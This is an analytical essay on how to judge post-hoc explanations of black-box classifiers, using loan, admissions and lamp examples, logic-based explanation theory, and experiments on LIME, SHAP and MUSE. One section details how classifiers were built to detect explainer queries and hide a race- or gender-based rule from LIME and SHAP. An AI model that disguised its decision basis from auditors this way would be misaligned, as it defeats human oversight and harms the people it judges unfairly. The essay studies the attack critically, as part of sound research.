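| Income, debt | pass | pass | pass |
| Income, guarantor | pass | pass | pass |
| Income, postcode | fail | pass | fail |
| Income | fail | fail | fail |
| Postcode, debt, guarantor | fail | pass | fail |

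The second clause rejects the explanation that cites income, debt and guarantor together, which may seem harsh. Strevens's procedure is just as strict about unnecessary premises, but he can then make the remaining premises less specific, as he did with the two scimitars. ELIMINATION has no such step. If $b$ required an income of at least £30,000 and the applicant earned £45,000, the rule would let us keep or drop the income figure, but not replace it with "at least £30,000". The exact income would then look like a difference-maker, just as the ball's exact weight did under Mackie's original condition.

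The rule also does not check what an explanation claims about the features it keeps. An explanation could cite income and low debt, add that the low debt counted against the applicant, and still pass. SHAP can give a feature very little credit, so deciding which features belong in $I_e$ requires choosing a cut-off below which a feature counts as irrelevant.

Sullivan sees a trade-off in applying the rule case by case. A method can succeed for some decisions even if it fails for others, but researchers have to test each decision separately. For some models, no short explanation of any decision passes. Suppose a lender approved applicants with an even number of "yes" answers. Leaving out any answer would leave the decision undetermined, so only the complete list would pass. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) informally conjectures that a decision function with useful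 local explanations for all data points must already be simple. If that is right, every complicated model makes some decisions that no local explanation usefully explains.

### PROB: holding often enough

PROB weakens whichever rule we put into it, using a threshold $t$:

$$\forall x\quad P\bigl(\text{rule}(x)\bigr)>t.$$

Sullivan cites Potochnik for the view that minimalist idealization needs only a probabilistic kind of relevance. However, it is unclear from the formula what is random. For a fixed applicant and a fixed $b$ and $e$, the two outputs either match or don't, so the probability of a match is 1 or 0. Read literally, PROB applied to MAP is therefore the same as MAP for any threshold from 0 up to but not including 1.

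To get a weaker rule, we have to specify what varies. If we draw an applicant at random from the lender's data, the postcode rule agrees with $b$ with probability 92.5%. If we instead treat all 16 combinations of the four features as equally likely, it agrees on only 10 of them, or 62.5%. With a threshold of 80%, it passes on the first reading and fails on the second. Both readings replace "for all $x$" with a random choice of $x$. We could instead keep the applicant fixed and take the probability over repeated runs of the explanation method. LIME takes random samples, so two runs can give different explanations of one decision.

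Drawing inputs from the lender's data makes the result depend on the data staying the same. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* proves that a small shift towards the inputs that a simplified explanation gets wrong is enough to reveal its errors. If the share of applicants whose postcode and income disagree rose from one in ten to one in five, the postcode rule's agreement with $b$ would drop to 85%.

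Sullivan doubts that PROB suits people who want to know why a model made a particular decision, since they want the actual reason rather than the most probable one. She thinks it could suit developers looking for bugs or bias. She also suggests that even an 80% threshold may be too low for causal entailment. The loan example supports her caution. When applicants are drawn from the lender's data, every threshold below 92.5% allows an explanation based on a feature that $b$ never uses.

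### Combining the rules

Sullivan suggests that an explanation may have to satisfy both MAP and ELIMINATION. She points to attacks on LIME and SHAP in which overall agreement is high even though the explanation hides the most important feature. A global rule can miss this, and a local rule reveals little about the rest of the model.

As written, the two rules together still allow a copy of $b$ with a list of every feature. Adding the second clause to ELIMINATION rules this out but creates a conflict with MAP. If MAP covers every combination of features, $e$ has to use income, debt and guarantor, because $b$'s output depends on all three. But the second clause rejects an explanation of this approval that cites all three. So if the features an explanation cites are the ones its formula uses, no explanation can satisfy both rules.

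The conflict disappears if we split an explanation into a rule for the whole model, tested with MAP, and a short list for the individual decision, tested with ELIMINATION. But a readable rule that passes MAP is already a replacement for the black box. Requiring the rule to agree with the model only on applicants similar to this one would be less demanding, though someone would have to decide who counts as similar, which is much like deciding what PROB ranges over.

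Sullivan also considers replacing the minimalist standard with multiple-model idealization, in which several models each capture a different aspect of one thing. Chemists, for example, use two models of molecular bonding that make incompatible assumptions. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations could be used together in this way, with a less demanding rule for each. In the loan example, the applicant learns more from the two minimal sufficient sets together than from either alone, because the pair shows that the guarantor and the low debt can substitute for each other. Sullivan admits that this approach needs a way to combine conflicting explanations, and that several explanations can confuse users.

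Agreement between methods would not show that an explanation is correct either, because all the methods may give the same wrong explanation, as Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* They therefore require each method to give consistent results on related cases before its agreement with other methods counts as evidence. This is sensible, but a method could consistently mistake postcode for income, so the consistency check can't replace a test of which features $b$ uses.

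Sullivan wrote in 2024 that she knew of no experimental test that captured ELIMINATION. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, come closer to one than studies of agreement rates do. They built a benchmark with synthetic correct explanations, based on interventions, and found significant limitations in nine widely used methods. But intervening on a feature means setting its value, which can give a different result from leaving the value open.

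### Fixing the notion of difference-making

Sullivan says researchers must decide what difference-making means before they choose a rule. She observes that Strevens leaves causality implicit and that his entailment looks much like logical deduction. ELIMINATION drops his requirement that the premises and steps be causal, so it is a logical test as written. Her other candidates for the meaning of difference-making are counterfactual, interventionist, probabilistic and mathematical.

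These notions disagree even about the loan example. A simple counterfactual test changes one feature at a time, and only income then makes a difference. An interventionist can set several features at once, and would find that debt matters when there is no guarantor. On the logical reading, either minimal sufficient set explains the approval. A simple probabilistic test even supports an explanation by postcode, since $b$ approves 67.5% of applicants from listed areas and only 7.5% of the rest. That difference disappears if we hold income fixed. On a mathematical notion, the output only has to follow from the function and the input, whether or not a causal process connects them.

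Schuster and Boge distinguish explanations that deduce an outcome from laws, explanations that cite statistically relevant factors, and explanations that describe mechanisms, and they think the right type depends on the purpose. They question a proposal close to the entailment rules, which treats a network's configuration as a law from which we deduce its output. They doubt that a network instantiates a law. Even if it does, the deduction would include every weight and feature, and we would still need to remove the irrelevant ones.

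*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that xAI outputs are better understood as causal explanations than as reasons, because giving reasons presupposes a decision-maker with recognizable concerns and beliefs. On this view, Sullivan's phrase "the actual reason for the decision" can only mean whatever produced the output.

*Position* (2026) goes further and describes explainable AI as causality in disguise. It offers proofs that the true structural causal model, a set of equations giving how each variable depends on its causes, is both sufficient and necessary for answering six core xAI questions. But it defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches this model's predictions, and it assumes that rival models differ on at least one of the questions. The necessity result follows almost directly from these assumptions, and it shows only that a wrong causal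 model gets at least one of the six answers wrong. Someone can still find out that $b$ ignores postcode by running $b$, without knowing what causes people to repay loans.

No published reply seems to have examined Sullivan's three rules in detail. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, take up her distinction between the model-model and model-world questions but do not use the rules. They object to the term "model-model" because it treats $b$ and $e$ as the same kind of model, as if $e$ might also represent the world. They prefer Fleisher's "model-of-model".

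Their main argument applies however well an explanation does on MAP or ELIMINATION. Scientists check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither check tests what causes the outcomes. Even if $b$ predicted repayment perfectly and everyone knew its exact rule, we still wouldn't know whether having a guarantor makes people repay, or whether people who already repay their debts find guarantors more easily. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses about the world if theory or evidence from outside the model supports them.

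## Leaving a feature's value open versus changing it

ELIMINATION makes sense if "removing" debt means leaving its value open and asking whether $b$ would approve the loan whatever the debt was. But we could also change low debt to high debt and see whether the approval survives. (Researchers also average over the possible values or retrain the model without the feature, which makes the question statistical.)

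When we test a single yes/no feature with everything else fixed, leaving it open and changing it give the same answer about whether it is needed. The answers can differ when we test a second feature. If we leave the debt open while testing the guarantor, the guarantor is needed, but if we restore the low debt first, neither feature seems to be needed.

### Leaving values open

Let $S$ be a set of features and $x_S$ the applicant's values on them. $S$ is sufficient for the output if

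$$\forall x'\quad x'_S=x_S\;\Rightarrow\; b(x')=b(x).$$

This is Strevens's removal of premises, applied to a function. The premises are $b$'s rule and one statement for each feature, such as "debt is low". Removing a statement leaves that feature's value open rather than denying the statement. Each member of a minimal sufficient set is then a non-redundant premise in Mackie's sense.

Computer scientists arrived at the same definition through logic. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) asked for the smallest set of features that, once fixed, keeps the decision the same however the others vary. They called it a prime-implicant explanation, after the term in logic for a shortest combination of conditions that guarantees a formula. Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva, who developed much of the later theory, call it an abductive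 explanation, and other authors call it a sufficient reason. The classifiers in the 2018 paper calculate a probability and answer "yes" if it is above a threshold. Once the threshold is fixed, such a classifier is an ordinary yes/no function, so a logical test is still possible when $b$ uses probabilities internally.

A simple deletion algorithm finds a minimal sufficient set. It starts with all the applicant's values fixed, opens them one at a time, and restores any value whose opening breaks the guarantee. In the loan example it might go as follows:

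1. Open postcode. $b$ approves with a listed or an unlisted postcode, so postcode stays open.
2. Open guarantor too. $b$ approves all four combinations of guarantor and postcode, so guarantor stays open.
3. Open debt too. There are now eight combinations, and $b$ refuses the two with high debt and no guarantor. Debt goes back to "low".
4. Open income, with guarantor and postcode still open. $b$ refuses the four combinations with inadequate income, so income goes back to "adequate".

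The result is {income, low debt}. If we try opening debt before guarantor, debt stays open and guarantor has to be fixed again, which gives {income, guarantor}. Every order keeps income, but none keeps postcode because $b$ never uses it.

One pass over the features is enough, because fixing more values never breaks a guarantee. If debt was needed when several other features were fixed, it is still needed when fewer are. A model with $n$ features therefore requires $n$ tests, although each test may be hard.

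The algorithm does not always find the smallest set of features. Shih and colleagues describe a classifier that decides university admissions from four yes/no features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam, and meeting the expected grade average. It admits anyone whose calculated probability is at least 50%. A student with all four features gets 99.7%. Work experience and good grades are enough to guarantee admission, since the lowest probability for a student with both is 90.6%. But if the algorithm opens work experience first, the probability falls only to 61%, still enough for admission, so that feature stays open. The other three features are then all necessary, and the student gets an explanation with three features when two would have been enough.

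*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) lets a feature in an explanation take any value in a set, a loosening step that ELIMINATION lacks. For example, an exact income can become "at least £30,000". The minimal sets of features stay the same.

The order in which features are loosened can matter here too. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) uses the example of a lender that approves an applicant if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. For an applicant with an income of 150,000 and savings of 20,000, loosening income first gives "income above 125,000 and savings of at least 20,000", while loosening savings first gives "savings above 15,000 and income of at least 150,000". Both statements guarantee approval, but neither gives the actual condition, which is that the weighted total exceeds 225,000. Strevens could use that total as a premise, but a method that loosens each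 feature separately cannot.

### Changing values

Changing one feature at a time identifies only income as a difference-maker in the loan example, and nothing in the admissions example. The student with all four advantages keeps her place if she loses any one of them, because her probability never drops below 56%. The test is clearly missing something if it finds no difference-makers for the best-qualified candidate.

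The remedy is to change several features together. A minimal change set is a set of features that can be altered to change the output, where no smaller subset is enough. In the logical literature this is a contrastive explanation, which *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) defines in nearly the same words. The approval has two minimal change sets, {income} and {low debt, guarantor}. Unlike the counterfactual explanations of Wachter and colleagues, a change set lists the features to alter without giving their new values.

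We can run the deletion algorithm in reverse to find a minimal set of features whose change could bring a refusal. We start with every feature free to change, then consider them one at a time, freezing each one if some change to the features still free would bring a refusal. If we freeze income first, changing both debt and guarantor can still bring a refusal, but changing only one of them can't, so the result is {low debt, guarantor}. If we leave income until last, the result is {income}.

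A hitting set for a family of sets shares at least one member with every set in the family. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal change sets, and vice versa. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) presents this duality as a recent result that builds on earlier work by Raymond Reiter.

To prove this, first suppose $S$ is sufficient. It must share a feature with every change set, because a change set entirely outside $S$ could alter the output while $S$ stayed fixed. Conversely, suppose $S$ shares a feature with every minimal change set. Then the features outside $S$ contain no change set, so altering them cannot affect the output, and $S$ is sufficient.

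In the loan example, a set that hits both {income} and {low debt, guarantor} must contain income and at least one of the other two. The minimal ones are {income, low debt} and {income, guarantor}, as the deletion algorithm found. The minimal sets that hit both of these are {income} and {low debt, guarantor}, which are the change sets again. According to *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023), the duality also holds when some of the input's values are missing, for example when an applicant leaves a box blank.

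It follows that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal change set. When we consider sets of features, leaving values open and changing them therefore both identify income, debt and guarantor as relevant and postcode as irrelevant. The two methods differ only in how they group the features. The one-at-a-time test is stricter than both because it accepts only features that appear in every minimal sufficient set. In the admissions example, it accepts none, since the sixteen possible students yield three minimal sufficient sets and no feature appears in all three.

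Low debt can count as making a difference to an approval that would have gone ahead without it. In *An Analysis of Difference-Making*, McHugh (2024) proposes that something makes a difference if some statement is true when it is present but not when it is absent. The statement doesn't have to be that the effect occurs. For example, "The applicant's income and debt guarantee approval" is true if her debt is low and false if it is high. In this sense, every member of a minimal sufficient set makes a difference. But raising an event's probability also satisfies McHugh's condition, so the condition is too weak to settle which test is best.

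### Whether low debt caused the approval

Theories of actual causation, meaning theories of what caused a particular event, give different answers in cases like low debt. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl represent a situation with variables and equations, and count something as a cause if changing it would change the outcome in suitable circumstances. Their definition has three versions, which differ in the circumstances they allow. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares them using a forest fire where lightning struck and an arsonist dropped a match, and either could have started the fire alone.

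The 2001 and 2005 versions let us give other variables values they did not actually have. If we suppose the arsonist dropped no match, the fire depends on the lightning. By the same reasoning, low debt was a cause of the approval, because the approval would have depended on it if there had been no guarantor. The 2015 version lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. With the guarantor in place, high debt would not have changed the approval, so low debt alone was not a cause. Low debt and the guarantor together were the cause. In a model that contains only the features and the output, the causes under the 2015 version are exactly the minimal change sets.

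Halpern sees merit in both treatments. The older versions count the lightning as a cause, as many people would. The newer version distinguishes this fire from one that needed both the lightning and the match, where each of the two counts as a cause by itself.

A lamp with three switches gives a better reason to prefer the newer version, from 2015. Each switch can be at −1, 0 or 1, and the lamp is on if at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1, while B and C are both at −1, so the lamp is on. B and C keep it on wherever A is set, and A appears in no minimal sufficient set and no minimal change set. Yet the 2001 and 2005 versions count A's position as a cause, because if B had been at 1, the lamp would have been on because A matched B, and moving A to 0 would have turned the lamp off. The 2015 version excludes A. An explanation of why the lamp is on should not cite a switch that matched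 nothing, so the older versions count too much as a cause when they allow the other variables to take values they did not actually have.

How Halpern's method classifies low debt also depends on which variables the model contains. Suppose the lender's software checks the debt first and looks for a guarantor only if the debt is high. It gives the same decision as $b$ for every applicant. But if we add a variable for "the software found a guarantor after finding high debt", Halpern's method classifies low debt as a full cause and the guarantor as not even part of one. The guarantor is now like the grandmother who stood ready to break the jar. Tests that use only inputs and outputs cannot detect how the software works, so the minimal sets stay the same either way.

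Richard Wright's NESS test, used in law, is closer to the minimal sufficient sets. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gives a definition inspired by the NESS test in which a cause is always a single factor. He also gives conditions under which his definition agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition of that time, and finds that all of Halpern and Pearl's examples meet those conditions.

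### Beckers's sufficient and counterfactual explanations

Beckers wants explanations that people can act on, and acting on one feature may alter another. In his example, savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit, and the lender applies the income and savings rule given above. Someone with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000, so the lender approves the loan. If the lender tells her that her income and deposit are sufficient, she may conclude that she can spend 20,000 of the savings, but doing so would lose her the loan.

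Beckers avoids this misunderstanding by distinguishing three kinds of sufficiency. Values are weakly sufficient if setting them produces the outcome as long as nobody interferes with anything else. They are directly sufficient if setting them produces the outcome whatever values all the other variables take, the test that defines minimal sufficient sets. Income and deposit are only weakly sufficient for the loan, whereas savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient. Strong sufficiency lies in between. The explanation specifies which variables must be left to respond as usual, here the savings, and every other variable may take any value.

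He treats counterfactual explanations the same way. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 is refused. She would need an income of just over 100,000 if her savings stayed fixed, but just over 85,000 would be enough if her savings grew with her income. A complete explanation therefore specifies which features change, which stay fixed, and which must be left free to respond to the change.

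Beckers requires an actual cause to be part of a good sufficient explanation, meaning one with nothing superfluous. The cause must also have an alternative value that would not have made the explanation better. He shows why the second condition is needed with the example of a fire that sets off the sprinklers, which put it out. The fire and the working sprinklers are sufficient for the building to survive. But the absence of a fire would have explained the building's survival without relying on the sprinklers, so the fire did not cause the building to survive.

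Beckers proves that if no input affects another, the second condition makes no difference and the three kinds of sufficiency coincide. Every member of a minimal sufficient set is then an actual cause. Low debt in the loan example is therefore a cause in its own right, as it was for Halpern and Pearl in 2001, but switch A in the lamp example is not.

| Test | Income | Low debt | Postcode | Lamp switch A |
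|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one feature at a time | yes | no | no | no |
| Member of a minimal sufficient set | yes | yes | no | no |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2015 | yes | part of a cause | no | no |
| Beckers, independent inputs | yes | yes | no | no |

When variables lie between the input and the output, Beckers's account can identify causes that no test on inputs and outputs alone would find. Suppose Billy rejects all religious applicants for a job and Cindy rejects all the others. Nobody gets the job, so changing an applicant's religion never changes the decision, and the empty set is sufficient for a rejection. Yet a religious applicant can truthfully say that Billy rejected her because of her religion. Her religion is also a cause under Beckers's definition, because it is sufficient for the rejection through Billy, whatever Cindy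 does. Beckers proposes using this definition to judge fairness. An auditor who saw only the inputs and outputs would wrongly conclude that religion played no part.

### How hard the sets are to find

The time needed to find these sets depends on how the model is written down. For a classifier given as a complete table of inputs and outputs, *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) reports algorithms that find explanations of both kinds in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. The loan example's table has 16 rows, but a table for 30 yes/no features would have more than a billion, so the result is of little help for models with many features.

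Minimal change sets are much easier to find for decision trees. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to find all of them in polynomial time by reading them off the tree. We can write the lender's rule as a tree that tests income, then debt, then whether there is a guarantor if the debt is high. Two paths end in refusal: "inadequate income", and "adequate income, high debt, no guarantor". For each path, we list the features whose values differ from the applicant's, and keep only the lists that don't contain a smaller one. This gives {income} and {low debt, guarantor}.

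Listing all the minimal sufficient sets can take far longer because there may be so many. Suppose a lender imposes 20 requirements, each of which can be met in two ways, and an applicant meets them all in both ways. There are 20 minimal change sets, one for each requirement, but $2^{20}$ minimal sufficient sets, more than a million. The full list of sufficient sets would not explain much to her. By the duality, the 20 change sets contain the same information, and she could read them in a minute.

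Shih and colleagues convert their probabilistic classifiers into decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. They can then find some kinds of explanation in time proportional to the diagram's size. The conversion is the slow step because it is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. For a simple classifier with $n$ yes/no features, the diagram can grow roughly in proportion to $2^{n/2}$.

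To show that a set of features is sufficient for a neural network's output, we have to rule out every combination of values for the other features that would change the output. A network can be built to compute any logical formula, so searching for such a combination is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula can be true, which is NP-complete. The deletion algorithm repeats this search once for every feature.

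Finding the smallest sufficient set adds another difficulty, because finding a smallest hitting set is also NP-hard. But *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern optimization software can do this in practice. The duality is therefore useful in practice, since collecting change sets and computing a smallest hitting set is often faster than searching for the smallest explanation directly.

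### Impossible inputs

"All values" can include combinations that no applicant could have. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with an adequate income unless the application lists both "has never borrowed" and "has defaulted on a loan", which cannot both be true. For an applicant with an adequate income who has never borrowed or defaulted, income is sufficient for approval if we exclude impossible combinations. If we include them, the explanation must also state that she has not defaulted.

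The second answer is better for her, because no real person with her income would be refused. But excluding impossible inputs can make an explanation include the wrong features. If postcode and income matched for every possible applicant, {postcode, low debt} would be a minimal sufficient set, even though $b$ does not use postcode. The entailment would depend on a perfect correlation, as it did with the European horn.

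In the actual loan data, postcode and income agree only 90% of the time, so every combination can occur and excluding impossible inputs changes nothing. Even a rare counterexample defeats a guarantee. A combination can be ignored only if it is strictly impossible, which data alone can rarely show.

Excluding impossible inputs can also make explanations harder to find. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) studies classifiers whose features obey known constraints, and defines better explanations as those that cover more of the permitted inputs. Checking that no better explanation exists is $\Pi_2^P$-complete. Problems in this class have the form "for every choice, is there a suitable response?", and computer scientists generally expect them to be harder than NP-complete ones. Here, for every rival explanation that would cover more inputs, the check must look for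 a permitted input on which the rival fails. Preferring wider coverage would not exclude postcode either, since {postcode, low debt} and {income, low debt} would cover the same people.

Halpern discusses a milder restriction, on abnormal situations instead of impossible ones. An assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the antidote caused the survival, because the victim would have needed it if the coffee had been poisoned. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock avoid this result by disregarding situations that are not at least as normal as the actual one. People may find their verdict more natural, but judgments about what is normal concern the world, and $b$'s rule applies equally to usual and unusual applications.

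Which inputs to include therefore depends on whether the question is about the model or the world. To find out which features $b$ uses, we should include every input that $b$ accepts. To tell an applicant why she got her loan, we can leave out inputs that describe people who could not exist, as long as we do not present the result as a list of the features $b$ used.

### A test for ELIMINATION

Sullivan wrote that she knew of no experimental test that captured ELIMINATION, but the logical literature already contained a procedure that came very close. In 2018, Shih and colleagues published a method that searches for features whose values make all the others irrelevant. ELIMINATION requires the same thing if "removing" a feature means leaving its value open. They designed the method to produce explanations, but the same check can grade an explanation from LIME or SHAP.

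Suppose LIME gives large weights to income and postcode and negligible weights to debt and guarantor. We fix income and postcode, leave debt and guarantor open, and search for a refusal. High debt with no guarantor produces one, so the explanation fails because income and postcode alone do not guarantee approval. If the search had proved that no refusal exists, we would have opened each cited feature in turn to check that it was needed.

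The proof requires access to the model's internals, or at least to a complete description of its behaviour. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, object that logic-based methods need a symbolic encoding of the model and usually require it to be linear or monotonic. (In a monotonic model, changing a "no" to a "yes" can never turn an approval into a refusal.) The objection about linearity and monotonicity is too strong, since logic-based methods also apply to neural networks. But the need for a symbolic encoding is a serious problem for COMPAS and other secret models.

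Without that access, the model is a black box in the strict sense, and an auditor can test ELIMINATION only by trying combinations of the open features. One counterexample shows that an explanation fails, but proving that it passes requires trying every combination, which is usually impractical. If 3,000 randomly chosen combinations all leave the output unchanged, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than one combination in a thousand would change it. This is a version of PROB. If 20 yes/no features are open and exactly one combination brings a refusal, a sample of that size would almost certainly miss it.

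Some researchers avoid the problem by setting the other features to a single "neutral" value instead of trying all values. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues define an explanation this way. In the loan example, with "no" as the neutral value, the method finds both minimal sufficient sets, because an applicant with "no" on every open feature is the hardest to approve. The shortcut fails for the lender who approves applicants with an even number of "yes" answers. Setting all four answers to "no" leaves zero "yes" answers, which is an even number, so the approval appears to depend on none of the answers when it depends on all of them.

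Another option is to build test cases with known correct answers. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues use models that predict the values of logical formulas, and score explanation methods against each feature's degree of responsibility. This is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other features we must change before the output depends on that feature. In the loan example, income has responsibility 1, low debt and the guarantor have 1/2 each, and postcode has 0. They calculate these values in time proportional to the formula's length if each variable occurs only once, as in the lender's rule. For other formulas, they use a search whose running time grows exponentially.

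Their benchmark corrects an earlier one by Tritscher and colleagues, which counted a feature as relevant only if changing it would change the value of the part of the formula it belongs to. When both sides of an "or" were true, neither counted, so an explanation method that cited low debt or the guarantor would have scored lower. A benchmark's correct answers can thus depend on whether it leaves values open or changes them one at a time, even when the formula is known.

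Responsibility is not quite a test of ELIMINATION either. In the admissions example all four features have responsibility 1/2, although work experience and good grades together guarantee a place and the other two do not. A method could therefore match the responsibilities perfectly without showing which features are sufficient together. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also introduce their own method, B-ReX, and find that it beats the other black-box methods on their benchmark. B-ReX estimates responsibility, so the comparison favours it. The result shows that B-ReX estimates responsibility well, but methods designed to measure something else may score badly for that reason alone.

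## How LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations fare in experiments

Most of the main experiments on these methods predate Sullivan's rules, and none was designed to test them. Sullivan compared published results, none of them her own, with the standards in her framework and concluded that failure is common. Some of those results bear directly on a rule, but others support less than she infers from them.

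### Agreement with the black box

MAP requires an explanation to match the black box on every input. Sullivan's evidence here is a 2019 experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, which used a five-layer neural network that had learned to diagnose depression from about 33,000 people's health records. It measured the share of people for whom the explanation and the network gave the same diagnosis. Sullivan reports that the best feature-importance method only approached 85% agreement and that LIME often scored lower.

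The best method, MUSE, describes the whole model with a set of if-then rules rather than rating the importance of features. The comparison included a version of LIME modified to produce rules, but not SHAP. Scores also depended on rule length. MUSE reached about 80% with an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least twenty to do as well. The 85% is therefore a rough guide to what readable explanations can achieve, not a measurement of LIME or SHAP as people normally use them.

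*Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020) reports similar figures for MUSE on other neural networks, with 83% to 88% on three tabular datasets but only 72% to 75% on three text datasets. All of these explanations fail MAP. With a threshold of 80%, MUSE would pass PROB on the tabular datasets but fail it on the text datasets.

Passing would not mean much, however, because the postcode rule's 92.5% is higher than all of these scores. *How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that when features are correlated, an explanation can agree perfectly with a black box while using entirely different features. The paper also adapts MUSE to prefer features that users consider relevant and omit those they would object to, and finds that whether an explanation includes race and gender drives users' trust.

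### Hiding race from LIME and SHAP

The best-known evidence on ELIMINATION comes from classifiers that researchers built to deceive. LIME and SHAP learn about $b$ by running it on artificial inputs, and these often look quite unlike real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this difference to build classifiers of the form

$$b(x)=\begin{cases} r(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

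Here $r$ is a biased rule that uses only race or only gender, and $h$ is a harmless rule that uses some other feature. A third classifier, trained on a mixture of real and artificial inputs, detects which inputs are real. Real people get the biased rule's decision, while LIME and SHAP mostly get the harmless rule's outputs.

They tried this on the COMPAS data, violent crime statistics for American communities, and German credit records. For the first two, $h$ used an invented feature uncorrelated with race, and for the credit records it used the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table gives the share of unseen cases in which, because of the attack, the feature that $r$ uses was no longer ranked first.

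| Data | Cases | Feature used by $r$ | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | race | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | gender | 91% | 85% |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack and 0 afterwards, while the invented feature's weight went from 0 to 0.42. The explanation after the attack fails ELIMINATION because, if we fix only the invented feature, the inputs still allowed include real defendants of another race, who get the opposite prediction.

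The invented feature does matter to $b$, however. Suppose the detector is perfect and both rules give this defendant the same prediction. Race alone does not guarantee that prediction, because $h$ can give a different one for an artificial input with the same race. Race and the invented feature together do guarantee it, because race determines the prediction for real inputs and the invented feature determines it for artificial ones. LIME's explanation was therefore wrong because it left out race. If we consider only realistic inputs, race alone explains the prediction.

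The results of the attack on SHAP are also less clear-cut than the table suggests. Against LIME, the disguised classifiers gave the same predictions as $r$ on all unseen real cases. Against SHAP, they did so for 91% of the COMPAS cases, 80% of the credit cases and 75% of the communities. So for at least a quarter of the communities the harmless rule produced the prediction, and an explanation that cited its feature was right. When $h$ combined two invented features, the attack on SHAP succeeded less often, removing race from first place in 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. SHAP's credits have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so when no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP divides the credit among several features.

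The attacks work only if the detector is good enough, as measured by its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. LIME's explanations became vulnerable once the score passed about 0.8, while SHAP's became gradually more vulnerable from about 0.45. Researchers are still working on defences, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

Sullivan says the manipulation suggests that feature-importance methods do not "robustly" conform to ELIMINATION. That is fair, because someone can build a classifier on which they fail, but it is not evidence of how often they fail on classifiers that nobody has disguised. On the undisguised COMPAS classifier, LIME's explanation for the defendant above cited only race, which is what ELIMINATION requires.

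She also cites the high agreement in this experiment as a sign of tension between global and local rules. But Slack and colleagues measured agreement between the disguised classifier and the openly biased one. They did not measure MAP, which compares a black box with its explanation. The tension is real, but *How do I fool you?* is better evidence for it.

Sullivan also cites a finding by Ghorbani and colleagues that a small change to the input can change an explanation a great deal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an unstable method can still be right every time. An explanation of the loan approval could switch from "income and low debt" to "income and the guarantor" for no good reason, and both versions would pass the causal entailment test, though the instability would be a nuisance for users.

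### Shapley values of irrelevant features

SHAP has a further problem that does not depend on anyone's dishonesty. A feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set can get credit, while a feature that belongs to one gets none. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give several small examples, one of which is equivalent to this rule for four yes/no features:

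$$b=(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee(x_2\wedge x_3\wedge x_4)\vee(x_1\wedge x_3\wedge\neg x_4).$$

For the input (0, 0, 1, 1), the output is 0. The minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {2, 4}, so feature 3 is irrelevant. If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are:

| Feature | In a minimal sufficient set? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | −1/8 |
| 2 | yes | −1/3 |
| 3 | no | 1/12 |
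| 4 | yes | 0 |

SHAP gives feature 4 a score of zero because its effects cancel. Learning feature 4 raises the average output from 1/8 to 1/4 if we already know feature 1, but lowers it from 1/8 to 0 if we already know feature 2. The remaining effects cancel in the same way. Yet knowing features 2 and 4 together guarantees the output, while knowing feature 2 alone does not.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that such errors occur even when the values are exact, so better approximation would not remove them. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any number of features above two or three, some yes/no functions have these problems, and they consider this a decisive reason not to base feature importance on Shapley values.

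The credit for feature 3 is easier to defend than they allow. In this rule, a "yes" on feature 3 can only push the output towards 1. The output was 0, so feature 3 counted against it, and its positive value is correct. A minimal sufficient set includes only features that secured the output, so it leaves out any that counted against it. The zero for feature 4 is much harder to defend, because anyone who drops features with no credit will drop one that helped to secure the output.

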